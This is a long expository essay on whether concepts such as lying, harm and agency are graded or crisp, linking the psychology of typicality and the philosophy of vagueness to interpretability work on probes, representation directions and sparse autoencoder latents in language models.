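*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when the category has an exact definition, so the problem is not only the wording. The study tested odd numbers and even numbers alongside everyday categories such as fruit and vehicles. Educated adults will say that 400 is a better even number than 798. Participants were also quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category, which psychologists had taken as another sign of family resemblance.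 In a third experiment, new participants were first asked whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They answered that odd numbers were well defined, and then gave them graded ratings anyway.

Typicality ratings therefore don't prove either that membership is graded or that it is all-or-nothing. The category "fruit" may still have partial members, but showing that requires other evidence.

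Armstrong and colleagues outline a theory that separates a concept from the procedure people use to identify its instances. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) illustrates the difference with grandmothers. A woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, but a typical grandmother has white hair, sits in a rocking chair and bakes cookies. Suppose a latent is highly active on a text about such a woman and only moderately active on one about a 42-year-old lawyer whose daughter has just had a baby. The latent could be tracking typicality, while the model answers questions about who is a grandmother in some other way, so the moderate activation wouldn't mean that the model represents the lawyer as only partly a grandmother.

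### Unstable answers

A more direct way to study membership is to ask people for a yes or no. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted their earlier answers. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, the students changed their answers on 22% of the intermediate items, but on fewer than 3% of the best examples and clear non-members.

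If each student had their own exact definition of furniture, students could disagree with each other, but none would change their answers in the second session. Carelessness doesn't explain the changes either, because it would have affected the clear cases as well. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. But students may also have changed their answers because they were unsure which side of an exact boundary the bookends fell on. The experiment is good evidence that people don't have a cut-off they can apply reliably, and weaker evidence that membership itself comes in degrees.

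Hampton compared these answers with typicality ratings from a separate group of students. Across 482 items, the correlation between an item's typicality and the share of people who accepted it as a member was 0.89. His explanation is that people judge how similar an item is to a prototype, an idealised member of the category, and answer yes if the similarity is above a threshold. The curve he fitted to the data is

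$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(-2.91 + 0.57\,t)$$

Here *t* is the item's mean typicality on a ten-point scale, adjusted for differences between the categories' lists of items. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The predicted share of people answering yes is 26% for an item with a typicality of 4, 48% for 5 and 86% for 7. So typicality and membership are closely related in everyday categories, but they don't have to be, as the example of odd numbers shows.

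Thirty-six items were far from the curve. For example, people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Hampton suggests that people rely more on appearance when judging typicality and more on an item's underlying nature when judging membership.

Sally's answer may be like the whale, since philosophers who deny that she lied can accept that her answer closely resembles a lie. In a follow-up, Hampton gave 20 participants extra options, including "only technically speaking a member" and "technically speaking not a member". A researcher collecting labels for lies could offer the same options, which would separate resemblance from membership better than a single 1-to-5 scale.

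### Clusters can have sharp edges

Whether a concept is a cluster depends on how many properties count towards it and whether any of them is required, not on whether it has a sharp cut-off. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) summarises a similar distinction by the linguist Geeraerts, who lists four characteristics of prototype categories: differences in typicality, fuzzy edges, family resemblance, and the lack of a definition by necessary and sufficient properties. A category can have some of these without the others.

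| | Sharp cut-off | No sharp cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One property | Odd number | Tall |
| Cluster of properties | A diagnosis that requires any five of nine listed symptoms | Agent |

Whether a whole number is odd depends only on whether dividing it by two leaves a remainder. "Tall" also depends on a single property, height, but there is no agreed height at which it starts to apply.

The diagnosis is a cluster because no single symptom is required. Nine symptoms can be present or absent in 512 combinations, and 256 of those include the five or more needed for the diagnosis. Two patients can both have the disorder and share only one symptom. But the rule is exact, so a patient with four symptoms doesn't meet it, and a patient with nine meets it no more fully than a patient with five, though the patient with nine may be more ill.

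The everyday concept of an agent is a cluster without a sharp cut-off. Participants can have many different combinations of Dowty's properties, and the meaning of "agent" doesn't determine how many of those properties are enough.

A rule that counts properties can be no more precise than the properties themselves. If one of the nine symptoms is "low mood on most days", some patients will be borderline for that symptom and therefore for the diagnosis. Even the definition of a grandmother has this weakness. Hampton cites the linguist Lakoff's point that "mother" may itself be a cluster, because the woman who provides the egg, the woman who gives birth and the woman who raises the child can be different people. Replacing the label "deceptive" with a checklist and a required number of ticks would probably make researchers' labels more consistent, but some of the vagueness would move into the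 checklist items.

### What to do with borderline cases

Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that Sally lied. The right label for her story depends partly on what a borderline case is, and philosophers disagree about that.

One view is that truth comes in degrees. "Sally lied" could then be 0.6 true, just as "this child is tall" becomes truer as the child grows. On this view, the ideal label is a number between 0 and 1, and rounding it to either end loses information. A detector that outputs 0.6 for Sally's case is correct. One awkward consequence is that, in the most common version, a statement joined by "and" is as true as its less true half. If "Sally lied" is half true, then so is "Sally lied and Sally didn't lie", which sounds like a plain contradiction.

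The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds instead that there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. The boundary of "tall" depends on how everyone uses the word, in a way too complicated to work out. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have shifted slightly without anyone noticing. Someone who classifies a borderline case correctly is therefore right only by luck, which isn't knowledge. This view keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Its main difficulty is explaining how loose everyday usage could fix an exact boundary.

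If Williamson is right, Sally's story has a correct label of 0 or 1, and the 60% is only evidence about which label is correct. Asking another thousand people might not help, because they would all fail to know where the boundary is for the same reason. A detector's output of 0.6 would represent uncertainty about whether a statement is a lie, rather than a partial lie.

On a third view, supervaluationism, a statement is true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. "Sally lied" may then be neither true nor false. A researcher who accepts this would label the clear cases and leave Sally's story unlabelled.

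The choice matters less for training a probe than for interpreting and evaluating it. With the usual training objective for classifiers, a story labelled 0.6 has the same effect as 100 copies of it, 60 labelled 1 and 40 labelled 0, if the total weight is the same. But a researcher who believes in degrees of truth should check whether the probe's scores rise with those degrees, for example with a rank correlation. On Williamson's view, AUROC is the right kind of measure, but nobody knows the correct labels for borderline cases, so it can't be computed for them. On the third view, AUROC is appropriate only for the clear cases.

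Even if truth comes in degrees, the share of people who say yes may not equal the degree of truth. On Hampton's curve, raising an item's typicality from 5 to 7 increases the share by 38 percentage points, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds about 5. A story that 95% of people call a lie may therefore be noticeably less of a lie than one that 99% call a lie.

### Typicality in language models

Researchers can also use psychologists' ratings of birds and furniture to test language models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. It used only models with public weights because the test requires access to a model's internal numbers.

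The models grouped the items much as people do. When the researchers clustered the items by the models' activations, the clusters matched human categories with a score of about 0.55 in each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers tested whether a model's vector for "robin" is closer to its vector for "bird" than the vector for a less typical bird is. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the human typicality ratings. The table gives some of the results for the vectors each model assigns to words before any further processing.

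| Model | Rosch, 48 items | Rosch, 552 items | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, a small model that doesn't generate text | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), a text generator | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (70B), a larger text generator | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the text generators had correlations below 0.15, and correlations weren't generally higher in later layers. In the layer where Llama 3's activations separated the categories best, its correlations were between −0.11 and 0.05. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but not much of their internal structure.

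That conclusion may be too strong. Cosine similarity compares two whole vectors, and a model could represent typicality along one direction that has little effect on the overall similarity. The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. The main text describes comparing an item with its category's name, but the table captions describe comparing it with the centre of its cluster. Taken literally, the captions also imply that a positive correlation is a mismatch with human judgements, though this is probably a wording error.

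A different test of the same Llama 3 model found much stronger gradients, but of amount instead of typicality. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model a few examples that paired a description with the matching word, followed by a new description. They then used the model's activations to predict human ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast or how large different animals are. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the scales had correlations above 0.5. These results show that Llama 3's activations contain fine distinctions between members of the same category. They don't show that models represent amount better than typicality, because the two studies also used different prompts and methods.

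Models also match human typicality ratings better when researchers ask them for ratings directly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with human ratings in a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman. An earlier study by Misra and colleagues, which tested older models on sentences such as "football is a sport", had found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.41. Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories in Italian, such as types of dog, and found low overall agreement between people and models, with large differences between subject areas.

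ChatGPT must compute its ratings from its activations, so they must contain information about typicality in some form by the time it answers. A single direction could represent typicality, or the model could compute it from separate properties such as flying, singing and being small.

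## What a cluster concept could look like inside a model

The evidence on agents, birds and furniture suggests a tempting argument against looking for a single deception feature:

1. Deception is a cluster concept. It applies when enough of a set of properties are present, and no one property is necessary.
2. A model that uses the concept represents it as a cluster.
3. The members of a cluster have no property in common.
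4. A single feature can only stand for cases that have a property in common.
5. Therefore, no single feature in the model stands for deception.

The fourth premise is false, and the other three need qualifying.

### The first three premises

The first premise needs separate evidence for each concept. In the ratings that White and colleagues analysed, the agent properties formed a tight cluster but the patient properties didn't. For lying, most philosophers would reject the premise, because they think a lie must be something the speaker believes to be false. Most of the people who judged stories like Sally's didn't require that, though everyone may have required an intent to mislead.

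The second premise assumes that the model's concept matches ours. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns to tell inputs apart only where doing so improves its predictions. Suppose that nearly all characters in the training text who mislead someone also say something false. A feature for false statements would then be almost as useful as one for the whole cluster, but it would not activate on Sally's story. The premise also fails to distinguish what a representation stands for from how it is built. For example, the single English word "furniture" covers both lamps and rugs, which have little in common.

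Whether the third premise is true depends on what counts as a property. Patients with the diagnosis that requires any five of nine symptoms have no single symptom common to all of them, but they all have at least five of the nine. If having at least five counts as a property, the third premise is false. If only the nine symptoms count, the third premise is true but the fourth is false, as a small calculation shows.

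### Four properties and one direction

Suppose lying is a cluster of four properties:

1. The statement is false.
2. The speaker believes it is false.
3. The speaker intends the listener to draw a false conclusion.
4. The speaker is hiding something.

Suppose also that a model has a direction for each property, **u**₁ to **u**₄, that each has length 1, and that they are all at right angles to each other. If *p*ᵢ is 1 when property *i* is present and 0 when it is absent, the activation for a story is

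$$\mathbf{x} = p_1\mathbf{u}_1 + p_2\mathbf{u}_2 + p_3\mathbf{u}_3 + p_4\mathbf{u}_4$$

Now add the four directions together to get a new one, **w**. The score of a story along **w** is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

which is the number of properties present.

A thief who denies a theft that everyone in the room has watched on video has only the first two properties. The thief knows the denial is false, but the denial will mislead nobody and there is nothing left to hide. Sally has only the last two properties. The two activations are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, but both score 2 along **w**. An honest mistake has only the first property and scores 1, as does someone who quietly keeps a secret. A threshold of 1.5 therefore separates Sally and the thief from the honest mistake and the secret. It also sorts all sixteen possible combinations correctly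 if a lie needs at least two of the four properties.

The result still holds if the properties have different weights, as in the scheme that made causation worth 10 points, or if the directions overlap a little. If every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.1, one property would score 1.3 and two would score 2.6, and the same threshold would still work.

So a single direction can represent a cluster concept without errors. It would pass two of the four tests of a crisp feature, one unit and few errors, but it would fail the test of two values, because its scores run from 0 to 4. A latent that subtracted 1.5 and replaced negative results with zero would be off for every non-lie, but its activation on lies would still be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. The activation rises with the number of properties a lie has, so it might track how typical the lie is, but not how serious, since a trivial lie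 can have all four properties.

### A lie as a mismatch

The second property on the list is harder for a model to represent than it looks. Whether a speaker believes her own statement depends on how two things compare: what she asserts and what she believes. Let *p* be some claim, such as "the shop is open". Score "asserts *p*" as 1 if the speaker asserts it and 0 if she denies it, and score "believes *p*" in the same way. If a direction gives these the weights *a* and *b*, the four cases score as follows:

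| | Believes *p* | Believes *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts *p*** | Honest: *a* + *b* | Lie: *a* |
| **Denies *p*** | Lie: *b* | Honest: 0 |

The two lies add up to *a* + *b*, and so do the two honest statements. The lies therefore have the same average score as the honest statements whatever the weights are, so no threshold can separate the lies from the honest statements. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR), meaning one or the other but not both.

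The model needs another feature to represent the mismatch itself. One way to compute it is to subtract "believes *p*" from "asserts *p*", replace a negative result with zero, do the same with the subtraction reversed, and add the two results. The total is 1 for both lies and 0 for both honest statements. Language models contain steps of roughly this kind between their layers, so they could in principle compute the mismatch. A single direction can then represent it, and it can be one of the properties in a larger cluster.

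Negation has the same structure, and researchers have observed the further feature appearing across layers. Adding "not" makes a true statement false and a false one true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions. One separates true from false among plain statements but gets negated statements backwards, and the other works for both. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. By the middle layers, the second had overtaken the first. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would find a "truth direction" that failed on negated statements.

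A probe that finds a mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, though. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two input features are common in language models. If so, some of them probably don't affect the model's behaviour. The paper's own toy model also had such a direction, but reading it out took weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for one of the original features. Standard training methods for probes penalise large weights, so a probe will tend to learn the simpler feature if that feature also fits the examples.

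If every speaker in a lie detection probe's training examples believes that *p* is false, the ones who assert *p* are exactly the liars. The probe could then get a perfect score on those examples by detecting "asserts *p*", but it would also label people who sincerely believe *p* as liars.

### Four possible arrangements

A weighted sum can pick out a cluster, but a model may not compute such a sum. In his 2008 blog post *Neural Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two simple networks that differ on this point. Both sort objects on a conveyor belt. "Bleggs" are typically blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow, and contain palladium.

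The first network has a unit for each of the five properties and connects every pair directly, using ten connections. The second uses five, connecting each property to a central unit that represents whether the object is a blegg or a rube. With 100 properties, the first would need 4,950 connections and the second 100. Given a furry egg, either network can predict vanadium. The first is better at exceptions. If red objects never glow, even when they are blegg-like in every other way, a direct connection between colour and glow can store that fact. Yudkowsky still guessed that the brain is closer to the second, because it is faster and uses fewer resources. Neither network can easily represent properties that predict one thing separately and another together. For example, sea-blue colour and a spherical shape might each suggest vanadium on their own but together indicate palladium. Yudkowsky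 notes that representing this would take extra units.

A sequel, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, points out that every unit in the first network corresponds to something you can check. In the second, the central unit leaves a further question open even after you have checked everything else. Suppose we know exactly what Sally said, believed and intended. A model like the second network could still have a separate number for whether she lied, while a model like the first would have no such number.

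These two networks correspond to the first two of four ways in which a language model might represent a cluster concept:

| Arrangement | Probes | SAE latents | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One summary direction**, separate from the properties | Work on new combinations of properties | One latent is active on very different cases | Removing the direction removes the concept's effects but leaves the properties intact |
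| **Property directions with no summary** | Also work on new combinations, because the probe does the adding | Latents for properties or common combinations, and none for the whole concept | Changing a direction has only the effects of that property |
| **Separate directions for subtypes**, such as flat lies and misleading truths | A probe trained on one subtype misses the others | Several latents, each reliable on its own subtype | Removing one subtype's direction leaves the others working |
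| **A curved surface or a region** | May put cases in the right order but misjudge the gaps, or may fail | Several latents, each covering one patch | Pushing in a straight line can take the activation somewhere it never normally goes |

The last arrangement is the hardest to picture. Suppose a model places mild, moderate and severe harms along a quarter of a circle, at (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Subtracting the first number from the second gives −1, 0 and 1, so a linear probe puts the three in the right order. But a researcher who moves in a straight line halfway from "mild" to "severe" reaches (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside the circle and isn't where the model puts moderate harms. A region causes a different problem, because a single threshold can't pick it out. Water is lukewarm, for example, only if its temperature is neither too high nor too low. Researchers have measured curved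 surfaces for some simpler concepts, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions. But a concept can take up several dimensions without being curved, as it would if the model represented it with four separate property directions.

A model can mix these arrangements. A claim that it represents a concept "linearly" could mean any of the first three. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the linear representation hypothesis in general is really a family of hypotheses.

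### Telling the arrangements apart

Directions for abstract concepts are easy to find. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honest and deceptive behaviour. For each pair of opposites, they averaged a model's activations over the stories on each side, then subtracted one average from the other to get the concept's direction. The directions correctly separated the two sides in languages and genres left out of the averaging. Using the directions, the researchers also found examples of every concept in real conversations or web text. Adding a direction to a model's activations changed what the model wrote in the expected way.

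A model with only property directions would produce the same results, so they aren't strong evidence for summary directions. Suppose that each of the four properties of lying is present in half of the deceptive stories and none of the honest ones. The difference between the averages is 0.5 along each property direction, which is half of **w**. This difference would separate new stories well. Adding it to an activation would add a little of every property, so the model's text should become more deceptive. The researcher would have a good summary direction even though the model had never computed a summary.

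*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) deliberately averages the representations of a category's members to build a "prototype direction" for a category such as "part of Asia". When a category has subtypes, such an average becomes less similar to each one as their number grows. If the subtypes' directions are at right angles, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of four subtypes, but only 0.2 with each of 25.

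The direction found for a concept can also depend on the opposite it is paired with, so Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair as the basic unit. If a researcher compares lies with honest mistakes, falsehood is on both sides and cancels out, so the direction captures only the other three properties: belief, intent and concealment. If the researcher compares lies with ordinary true statements instead, the direction also captures falsehood. Either direction could equally well be called the model's "lying feature".

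A direction that classifies well isn't necessarily the right one either. With eight stories on each side, the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues found had median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions computed from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a similar gap for truth, where a direction found without training a probe had an AUROC of 0.938 and a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.989. Because a linear probe is also a single direction, this result doesn't show that truth needs more than one, although the paper describes the probe as using information that the single axis discards.

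Interventions are a better way to distinguish a summary from a sum. A story with the first two properties has activation (1, 1, 0, 0) along the four property directions. If the model has no separate summary, removing the component along **w** leaves (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which halves the first two properties and gives the other two values they never normally have. If the model has a dedicated summary direction at right angles to the properties, removing the component along it leaves (1, 1, 0, 0) unchanged, so the model should still answer correctly when asked whether the statement was false and whether the speaker knew it. The dedicated direction is hard to find, because a difference between averages would mix it with the four property directions.

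A second difficulty is that the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two groups from the direction in which an activation has to move for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between how a model represents a feature and how a probe can access it. Suppose lying adds 1 to one coordinate and 10 to another, but the second coordinate also varies by hundreds with the topic. A probe would rely almost entirely on the first coordinate, while an intervention would need to change mainly the second. The two directions would be nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. So even if pushing along a probe's direction does nothing, the model may still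 have a summary direction elsewhere.

One way to test whether subtypes share a direction is to train a probe on each and compare them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) did this for kinds of harm. In all but one layer of one model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. That favours a shared direction over separate ones, but the probes may look alike partly because they all learned what sets harmful text apart from harmless text, and the remaining variation could still distinguish the subtypes. The study then removed the original directions and trained new probes, which also lay close to a single line, at right angles to the first. The first direction was therefore not the only one from which a probe could learn something about harm.

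Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, worked in the opposite direction, from a probe back to what feeds into it. They used a relative of the SAE that breaks down a model's computation into latents. For a toxicity probe on the small model Gemma 2 (2B), two latents in the first layer carried most of the signal. One was active on insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong swearing and slurs. The seemingly single toxicity direction was at least partly a sum over kinds of toxic language. Their truthfulness probe drew on a more scattered set of latents, including one for place names, which was useful because many of the false statements put cities in the wrong country.

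### Are meanings made of features?

If a model has property directions but no summary direction, its concept of a lie is in some sense made up of its features for falsehood, intent and so on. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) examines a general version of this idea, which he calls the feature composition view. On this view, a model's meaning for "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Each feature contributes by degree, depending on how far it shifts the word's activation along its direction, whereas older theories of this kind treated each part as either present or absent.

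One argument for the view is that it must be true because an SAE rebuilds activations by adding latents together. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips will be interchangeable and you can rebuild the words from them, but the strips aren't parts of the words' meanings. Being able to rebuild something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces are meaningful, so the case for the view has to rest on what the latents respond to.

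The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised several objections to the older theories, and Grindrod thinks the new version can answer some of them. Fodor complained that philosophers had found hardly any successful definitions beyond words like "bachelor". Grindrod suggests that philosophers may have failed because they only considered parts of meaning that were wholly present or wholly absent. Fodor also objected that psychologists had found little sign of word meanings having parts. Grindrod replies that features learned from huge amounts of real language are a new kind of evidence.

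Fodor's residuum problem is harder. If "red" means *colour* plus something else, we should be able to take away *colour* and see what is left. But whatever is left has to pick out red things and nothing else, and anything that does so is already a colour, so the supposed part *colour* was redundant. Grindrod adds that degrees make this worse, because we would also have to make sense of halving the *royal* in "king". He doesn't offer a solution.

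Beckmann and Queloz's point that an activation can reflect strength of evidence rather than an amount answers the part about halving. A *royal* activation at half its usual strength could then be the model's response to a man who may or may not be the king. That doesn't help with "red", but concepts like lying and agenthood are less exposed to Fodor's problem. A typical lie without the intent to mislead could be a bald-faced lie like the thief's. If the speaker's disbelief is also removed, it could be an honest mistake. Removing one of Dowty's properties likewise usually leaves a possible participant.

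Grindrod rejects the feature composition view for a different reason. He argues that the latents SAEs find don't look like the building blocks of meaning. In a random sample from Gemma 2 (2B), he found latents for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations. He also looked at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where four latents contributed noticeably. The strongest was a latent for forms of the word "grow". If that latent already supplies the meaning, the others have little to add, much as with "red".

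He traces the problem partly to the pressure on SAEs to use few latents at once. A small SAE might learn *blue* and *square*, while a larger one learns *blue square* as a single latent, so that it can activate one latent instead of two. The same would happen to the four properties of lying. If each dictionary direction has length 1, rebuilding Sally's activation from separate latents for intent and concealment takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity. A single latent for the combination takes √2, or about 1.4. With enough latents available, an SAE might therefore learn one for each common pair of properties. A researcher would then see what looked like subtypes of lying, even though the model represented only the separate properties.

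Grindrod's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that latents are the parts of a concept than against the claim that the concept has parts at all. He concludes that we should think of features as meaningful units on a level with words, not as more basic units that make up word meanings. A model could still detect a lie by combining several such features, since the inputs to a weighted sum don't have to be basic.

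### Could a yes-or-no output sharpen the concept?

Even if people's concept of harm is graded, a model often has to choose between two options, such as refusing a request or answering it. Training might then push it to turn a graded score into a nearly two-valued feature. Beckmann and Queloz give two reasons to take this idea seriously: a model organises its inputs according to what its outputs require, and the steps between its layers act like thresholds, letting strong signals through and suppressing weak ones. Dowty's selection principle similarly turns graded bundles into a two-way choice between subject and non-subject.

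Sharpening would be easy to compute. Start with the score *s* from the four properties, which runs from 0 to 4. Subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero, then do the same after subtracting 2, and take the difference:

$$\max(0, s-1) - \max(0, s-2)$$

The result is 0 for scores of 0 or 1, and 1 for scores of 2, 3 or 4. A direction carrying this number would pass the two-value test that **w** failed.

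But a model can make sharp choices without having a sharp feature. At the last step, it turns scores into probabilities, and a large multiplier there has much the same effect. Suppose the probability of refusing is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(s-1.5)}}$$

With *k* = 1, a score of 1 gives a 38% chance of refusal and a score of 2 gives 62%. With *k* = 10, the chances are under 1% and over 99%. The feature is equally graded in both cases, and only the multiplier *k* differs. A model also doesn't have to be decisive. It can refuse a borderline request 60% of the time, or answer part of it with a warning.

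If a model does develop a sharp feature, it may represent refusal rather than harm. A refusal can have other causes, such as a rule against giving medical advice, and other tasks, such as explaining how dangerous a chemical is, may still require graded information about harm.

Experiments by Palit and colleagues give some support to this separation. For each prompt, they identified the latents that contributed to the probe's toxicity score and those that contributed to the model's next word. Removing the latents that contributed only to the toxicity score cut it from about 103 to 41 in Gemma 2 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and left the toxicity score almost the same. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes an abusive message, and the model can represent the abuse and still continue with a neutral word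 such as "removed".

They conclude that representing a concept and producing an output are separable, but their method partly guarantees that result, because each group excludes the latents that contribute to both. Removing the shared latents lowered the toxicity score further, to about 37, and changed the next word in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, the shared latents affected the score far more than the probe-specific ones did, and removing them changed the next word in 67% of cases. The next word of a report is also a poor stand-in for a decision to refuse, since it may have little to do with toxicity.

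A more direct test would give the model the same borderline requests under two different instructions, one to answer or refuse and the other to rate how harmful the request is from 1 to 5. If training has sharpened the concept itself, the feature should be close to two-valued under both instructions. If training has sharpened the decision instead, the feature should still take intermediate values when the model gives a rating. When the model has to choose, those values should disappear only in the later layers, if at all.

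## What sparse autoencoders do with a graded concept

A researcher testing whether a model's harm feature is graded first needs a candidate feature, and an SAE's dictionary is an obvious place to look for one. But researchers train an SAE to rebuild activations with as little latent activity as possible, and the dictionary that does this best may not have a latent for each concept. For a cluster concept, giving the textbook cases their own latent can reduce that activity.

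### Why the best examples can get their own latent

Suppose the four properties of lying from earlier (falsehood, disbelief, intent and concealment) each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A textbook lie has all four properties, so its activation is (1, 1, 1, 1). Rebuilding it from four latents, one for each property, takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 units of activity.

Now suppose the dictionary also has a latent that points along the sum of the four directions. The sum has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so the latent's unit-length direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An activity of 2 on this latent rebuilds the lie exactly, with half the sparsity penalty of using the four separate latents.

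The saving is smaller for cases with fewer properties. If a case has *n* properties, separate latents cost *n*, while a latent made for exactly that combination costs √*n*:

| Properties present | Cost with separate latents | Cost with one latent for the combination | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The textbook latent doesn't help with weaker cases. Sally's answer has only intent and concealment, so its activation is (0, 0, 1, 1). Any activity in the textbook latent would add falsehood and disbelief to the copy, and no other latent in this dictionary could remove them, because a latent's activity can't be negative. So an exact copy still needs the intent and concealment latents, with a sparsity penalty of 2.

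The model's activations contain only four properties, and a case can have more or fewer of them. The sharp edge comes from the SAE. This dictionary has a latent with an activity of 2 on every textbook lie and 0 on everything else, which would look to a researcher like a crisp feature for lying.

An extra latent doesn't always go to the textbook cases, because the frequency of each kind of case also matters. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent. A latent for intent plus concealment would save 0.59 on every answer like Sally's and on every textbook lie, since textbook lies include that pair. A latent for textbook lies would save 2, but only on textbook lies. The pair latent is the better choice once answers like Sally's are more than about 2.4 times as common as textbook lies. Two SAEs for the same model could therefore divide up lying differently if one was trained on court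 transcripts and the other on advertising.

A real SAE can only approximate the sparsest arrangement, because it computes each latent from a single weighted sum. The falsehood latent would have to stay at 1 when one or two of the other three properties are present, then drop to 0 when all three are. But each property changes a weighted sum by a fixed amount, so if adding any one of them makes no difference, adding all three makes none either. A weighted sum does work for a pair, because intent minus concealment is 1 when only intent is present and 0 when both are, as the arrangement requires. So a clean latent for a pair of properties should be easier to learn than one for a larger bundle.

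The textbook latent also overlaps with every property latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two latents by multiplying the overlap between their directions, how often both are active, and how strongly they are active when both are. In the ideal arrangement, the textbook latent is never active alongside a property latent, so their interference is zero despite the overlap. Comparing two latents' directions is therefore a poor way to find out how an SAE uses them.

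### Splitting and absorption

The same saving helps explain two patterns in real SAEs. One is feature splitting, where a single latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, "math" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for the small model Gemma 2 (2B) with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, since a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

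The other pattern, called feature absorption, is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with "s". The SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leave the general latent off, so the general latent misses some words it should cover.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four known features, all at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that the second feature, present 5% of the time, occurred only alongside the first, present 25% of the time. The second latent now pointed along the sum of both features, and the first latent was active only when the second feature was absent.

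"A is for Absorption" tested real models on first letters, which nobody disputes. One latent in Gemma 2 looked like a detector for tokens starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word, and a latent for the word "short" was active instead. A probe had found a "starts with S" direction, and the "short" latent's cosine similarity with it was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active as the main latent is when it fires, so it contributed roughly as much of the probe's direction.

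Switching off the "short" latent also weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of the "short" latent along the probe's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

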